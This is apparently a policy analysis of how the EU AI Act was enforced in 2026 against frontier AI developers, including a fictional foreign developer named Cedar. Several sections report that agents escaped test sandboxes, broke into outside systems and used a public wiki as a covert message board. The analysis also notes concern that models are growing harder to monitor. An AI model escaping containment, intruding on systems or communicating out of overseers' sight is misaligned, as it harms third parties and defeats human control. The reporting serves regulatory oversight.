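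Member states that lack national authorities are also less able to work with the AI Office. A state without a single point of contact can't use the four-month procedure as written. Another paragraph lets a market surveillance authority send a simpler request, with no deadline for the answer, but a state without such an authority can't use that either.

The Commission can take slow governments to court. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to begin formal proceedings, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. Earlier in the year, Germany had suggested giving governments more time, or a pause before any proceedings, and Ireland wanted legislators to consider the idea.

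### How much should Brussels supervise?

In February, Estonia questioned whether giving the AI Office exclusive power over some systems was compatible with the limits on EU action, and wanted the office to handle only cross-border cases. Liisa Pakosta, its justice and digital affairs minister, now considers central EU oversight the best solution. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports her view and the Commission's criticism of Estonia's delays. This change of position is understandable, since a small state has to find scarce experts for an authority that may handle few cases.

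Under central supervision, a company also deals with one regulator, and one team can test a product sold in 27 countries. Poland recognised these technical and organisational advantages despite its concerns. The benefit is greatest when the same developer controls the model and the product, because investigators can trace a fault from one to the other without asking another authority for help.

Governments' objections were mostly about systems, not models. Germany argued that responsibility would depend arbitrarily on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. A bank's credit-scoring tool might have moved from a financial supervisor to the AI Office just because the bank had trained its own model. The final exception for financial institutions largely addresses that concern. It was a good change because a financial supervisor knows much more about lending than the AI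 Office does.

Austria's main objection was that supervision of police, migration and the courts needs an authority free from political functions, which the AI Office, as part of the Commission, is not. The final exceptions meet much of this objection, but not for models. The Commission decides which models pose systemic risk while also promoting Europe's AI industry and negotiating with foreign governments. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Euronews, September 2026) reported a call for a separate EU body. Such an agency could combine central expertise with more distance from politics, but creating it would require new legislation.

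Ireland was concerned that central supervision of platforms would weaken the authorities of the country where a company is established. It suggested that those authorities act first, with the AI Office taking over only if they had not acted. Legislators rejected this. More than a year after the deadline, 16 states still could not confirm their authorities, so the Irish plan would have delayed many cases until a regulator was in place. Austria, which had argued strongly for national supervision of sensitive areas, had still not appointed an authority by November.

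The AI Office's limited capacity is a better argument against giving it more work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's powers over models were about to begin. The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, but gives no figure. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, described criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. If the same small group of experts must also deal with chatbots and platforms, it will have less time to test models near the systemic-risk threshold.

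The case for supervising models centrally is strong, because the law requires one comparison across the whole market, which national authorities could not make consistently. The present compromise for systems seems reasonable, provided that national authorities are in place. The Commission could improve it with little effort by asking every authority to record which model a faulty product uses and to share that record with the AI Office. Otherwise, if authorities in Finland, Spain and the Netherlands each found a fault in a different hospital product, they might never learn that all three products ran on Maple's model.

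## Supervising providers outside the EU: the record since August 2026

Most frontier developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and many of their closest rivals are Chinese. The AI Office can supervise them because the Act's duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based.

Article 2 applies the rules for models to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers foreign providers of AI systems if people use the systems' output in the EU, but it has no equivalent provision for models. A foreign developer whose model affects Europeans but is never placed on the EU market is therefore hard to bring under these rules.

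### A representative in the EU

Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before it places a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

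The representative gives the AI Office a point of contact in the EU and a set of documents, but can hand over only what the provider supplies. The weights, the training logs and the engineers who understand them usually remain outside the EU.

Providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative in the EU for an open-source model unless the model poses systemic risk. If a foreign company publishes an open-source model that may be as capable as the best ones, the AI Office may therefore have no representative to ask when it is deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

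### What counts as placing a model on the market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The Commission guidelines give a broad list of examples, including access through an API, a download from a public repository, and a chatbot or mobile app that runs on the model. The table shows how the guidelines apply to the cases that matter most for foreign developers.

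| What the developer does | Is the model on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Offers EU customers an API or a chatbot | Yes |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Yes |
| Uses the model internally in a process that is essential to a service it sells in the EU | Yes |
| Uses the model internally only to develop its next model | Probably not |
| Sells the model outside the EU to a customer that builds it into a product for the EU | Yes, unless the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU |

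### Models used only inside the company

The fourth case matters because the incidents of summer 2026 happened during internal tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in internal software to leave an isolated test environment, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. At Anthropic, a testing partner had misconfigured an environment meant to be a simulation, leaving Claude with real internet access. Claude entered the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

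Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

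This rule is hard to find in the Act. An agent that escapes from a test affects other people, but nobody has supplied it to them for distribution or use. The Act excludes research and testing before release, except for "testing in real-world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

The Commission has a better argument if the tested model is already on sale in the EU. The Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate risks extends to a model's development. The guidelines treat a provider's later versions as the same model, so the duty should also cover tests of a new version. Bloomberg's sources for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* described a similar theory, in which the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

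The Commission's case is weaker for an entirely new model. The Act's definition excludes models still in development, yet Article 52 can require notification before training is complete, the same conflict that arises with evaluations before release. If the definition prevails, an unreleased model can't be classified as posing systemic risk under Article 51, however capable it is. A recital supports the Commission, stating that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. A court would have to decide between these readings.

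The Commission's public statements don't show which argument applies to the 2026 incidents. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

### Models withheld from the EU

Suppose Cedar, a fictional developer in Singapore, sells access to a frontier model everywhere except the EU. Its terms forbid customers from using the model in the EU or building it into products for the EU market. Cedar then has no duties under the Act.

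If a company in Lyon ignores Cedar's terms, which exclude the EU, and sells a product that runs on Cedar's model, the guidelines treat the Lyon company as the model's provider. It would have to document the model and, if the model poses systemic risk, evaluate and secure it, most of which it could not do with only API access. The rule is still useful as a deterrent, since a company that understood it would not build the product. If Cedar had merely not advertised in Europe, without excluding the EU in its terms, Cedar would remain the provider.

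Withholding a model from the EU market protects Europeans from only some of its risks. Cedar's customers in other countries could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and an agent that escaped from one of Cedar's tests could attack it too. The EU would have to rely on criminal law, cybersecurity law and help from Singapore. The Commission's most severe sanction, taking a model off the market, would have no effect on a company that was already withholding its model.

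If Cedar sold access to only ten banks in the EU, the model would still be on the market there. Giving an EU agency temporary access for testing probably wouldn't count as placing it on the market, because Cedar would not be supplying the model commercially.

### Open weights after release

A foreign company that publishes a model's weights without excluding the EU has placed the model on the EU market, and it remains responsible for doing so even if it later deletes the files. The Commission can fine the company and order it to remove the original download, but it can't recall copies that other people have saved, renamed or uploaded elsewhere.

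The company also can't report incidents it doesn't know about, and if a criminal runs a copy on a private server, the company has no account records or usage logs to check. Someone who modifies a copy becomes its provider only if the change is significant enough, so in many cases no one in the EU has safety duties for the copies in circulation.

To prevent harm from open models, the Commission therefore has to act before release. It has some chance of doing so when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because the Act requires the provider to notify it. A smaller model that turns out to be dangerous may attract attention only after thousands of people have downloaded it.

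### The first requests

Just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, an official told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the July incidents before they became public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a partner at Prighter, which represents AI providers in the EU, so he has a commercial interest in the subject but is also likely to know when the letters arrived. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information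 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

The requests covered safety and security, including how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. They also covered copyright and the training summaries that all providers must publish.

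Sources also disagree about how many companies received them. Mondaq applies the figure of "more than 30" only to the copyright strand. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had written to more than 30 companies "in two main areas". Boursorama and Borak also use the figure for all the requests. Regnier's statement is the best evidence, so "more than 30" should be read as the total. The Commission has not published a figure for each strand.

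According to Mondaq, requests to model providers under Article 91 are binding, although companies can decline to answer some requests about AI *systems*. A reply may sound optional because the letters were titled "Simple request for information".

The Commission can ask any provider for information to check whether it complies, so a request does not mean the Commission has formally accused the company of breaking the law, let alone found that it did. Some headlines from October nevertheless described the requests as an investigation. Regnier refused to name the recipients because these were only requests for information.

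According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. To send them, the AI Office must have had some working view of which providers had such models. It has not published that view, so the companies that received the extra questions know more than their customers do about how the category works in practice.

### Incident reports and talk of recall

On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that the company had filed an incident report about it. Cornelißen's chronology, which draws on several news agencies, gives both dates.

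It is unclear whether OpenAI's report was late. Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the public confirmation. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But leaving messages on a wiki doesn't clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm, so OpenAI may not have had to report it.

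The definition makes sense for incidents that harm people, but it can exclude incidents that warn of future harm. If hundreds of agents communicate through somebody else's website without permission, that may be a serious failure of control even if the damage is trivial. A supervisor assessing whether a model poses a risk of loss of control needs to know about such cases before anyone gets hurt.

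On 11 September, researchers published an account of an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The same day, Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall" AI models in extreme cases. The Commission already had these powers, and he did not announce that it would use them against a particular model.

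By then, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. This was progress since May, when OpenAI had offered the EU access to its newest model but talks with Anthropic were still at an early stage, according to MEXC's *Brussels opens separate AI safety talks with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Cornelißen does not describe the terms of ENISA's access or suggest that the agency was carrying out a formal evaluation under Article 92. Its results could still help the AI Office decide what to investigate. But if access depends on an informal agreement, the company can limit what the testers see, so a reassuring result would deserve less weight.

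### The scientific panel and the second round of questions

Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies for information, as dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported. None of the Chinese companies has signed the Code, so the AI Office has to ask how else they comply.

On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents involved had attacked European, Australian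 and American sites.

The panel then contributed questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

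The panel's questions were useful, although contributing them didn't require its strongest power, the qualified alert. No such alert appears in the published summaries of its meetings. Contributing questions requires no majority vote and lets the AI Office use binding powers that the panel lacks. But the AI Office remains free to decide what to do with the answers, whereas an alert would have forced it to respond within two weeks.

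Accounts of the timing differ again. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported by 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying that article, adds that the AI Office had sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Bloomberg's sources also date the questions about the incidents to October. But Virkkunen said on 9 November that the Commission had sent the specific questions on Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

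Virkkunen's account is more precise and fits KultureGeek's statement that each company had received two requests. The August request covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring in general, and the November request covered the incidents themselves. The October reports probably combined the first request with preparations for the second, or with informal contacts.

Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture of how many had occurred or which ones had affected Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

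Any reporting duty is limited because even an honest provider can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The victim may be the owner of a small website who doesn't know that an AI agent was responsible. The AI Office therefore also needs information from other sources. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

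### Where matters stood on 4 December

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. This was 18 days after the second request and about four months after the incidents became public.

On 4 December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, although the decision might not come until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No public source up to that date records a formal proceeding, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine under the rules for models.

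Both companies have disclosed that agents escaped. If the Commission opens a case, it will also have to show that the models were subject to Article 55 at the time and that the company's risk assessment, testing or security fell short of what the Act requires. A testing partner's mistake, as in Anthropic's case, doesn't in itself prove that Anthropic had assessed the risk badly. The Commission could ask whether Anthropic had considered such a mistake likely, whether it had checked the partner's set-up, and how long it took to notice the intrusions.

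Much of the evidence for these questions is in internal emails, test plans and logs held in the United States. The companies have an incentive to answer fully, because a misleading answer can lead to a separate fine. But without a power to search their premises, the AI Office would struggle to notice if a company left out an incident that nobody outside it knew about.

### Pressure from Washington

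Any decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would also have diplomatic consequences. Shortly before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings over the AI incidents to increase these tensions.

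There is no public evidence that this pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act. The Commission sent binding requests to American companies despite Trump's threats. But outsiders can't rule out that the pressure affected its timing, since officials could be asking questions slowly because they want solid evidence or because they are wary of Washington's reaction.

American politics isn't uniformly hostile to supervision. Virkkunen told ECO that several US states were already investigating such incidents. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time.

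Such cooperation could solve problems that the AI Act can't. American investigators can demand records and question witnesses in the companies' home country. They could also look into a model that its developer never released in the EU. The Commission would still have to prove its own case, but it would depend less on what each company chose to disclose.

### The case for dialogue and the case for using the powers early

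The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". Its officials had been meeting providers since 2025 to discuss how the providers assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission presented these meetings as continuing after August 2026. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission always starts by requesting information and can then open an investigation.

There are good reasons for this approach. Companies know their models better than any regulator, and they are more likely to admit uncertain findings if they don't expect each admission to lead to a penalty. Dialogue is also quick. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the July incidents before its enforcement powers took effect. And if the Commission lost an early case because it had misread the Act, every other provider could rely on the judgment.

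Civil-society groups reply that providers will take the rules seriously only if they expect the Commission to use its powers. In a letter sent before August, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and to look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible disaster.

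In November, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a more specific appeal in an open letter to the EU's heads of government. They called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as their training compute and test results, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. Members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also supported the letter.

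Staffing limits how quickly the AI Office could do this. According to Soares, it had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team in July, and the Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office has reason to prefer dialogue, which takes fewer resources than litigation, but also to choose a few important cases and pursue them properly.

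Experience from the first four months suggests that the Commission should use its information powers early. Voluntary briefings began in July, but Virkkunen still lacked an overall picture in November, whereas specific binding questions produced replies within three weeks. The Commission could have asked those questions in August with little downside, because a binding request still allows dialogue and does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

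The case for early fines is weaker while it remains unclear how the Act applies to internal testing. A formal proceeding could help settle that question, and the Commission can close one without a penalty. Its best first case would be an incident that affected a system in the EU and involved a model already on sale there at the time. The Graz wiki is such a system, but whether that incident qualifies also depends on which model the agents were running on and whether that model, or an earlier version, was already available to European customers.
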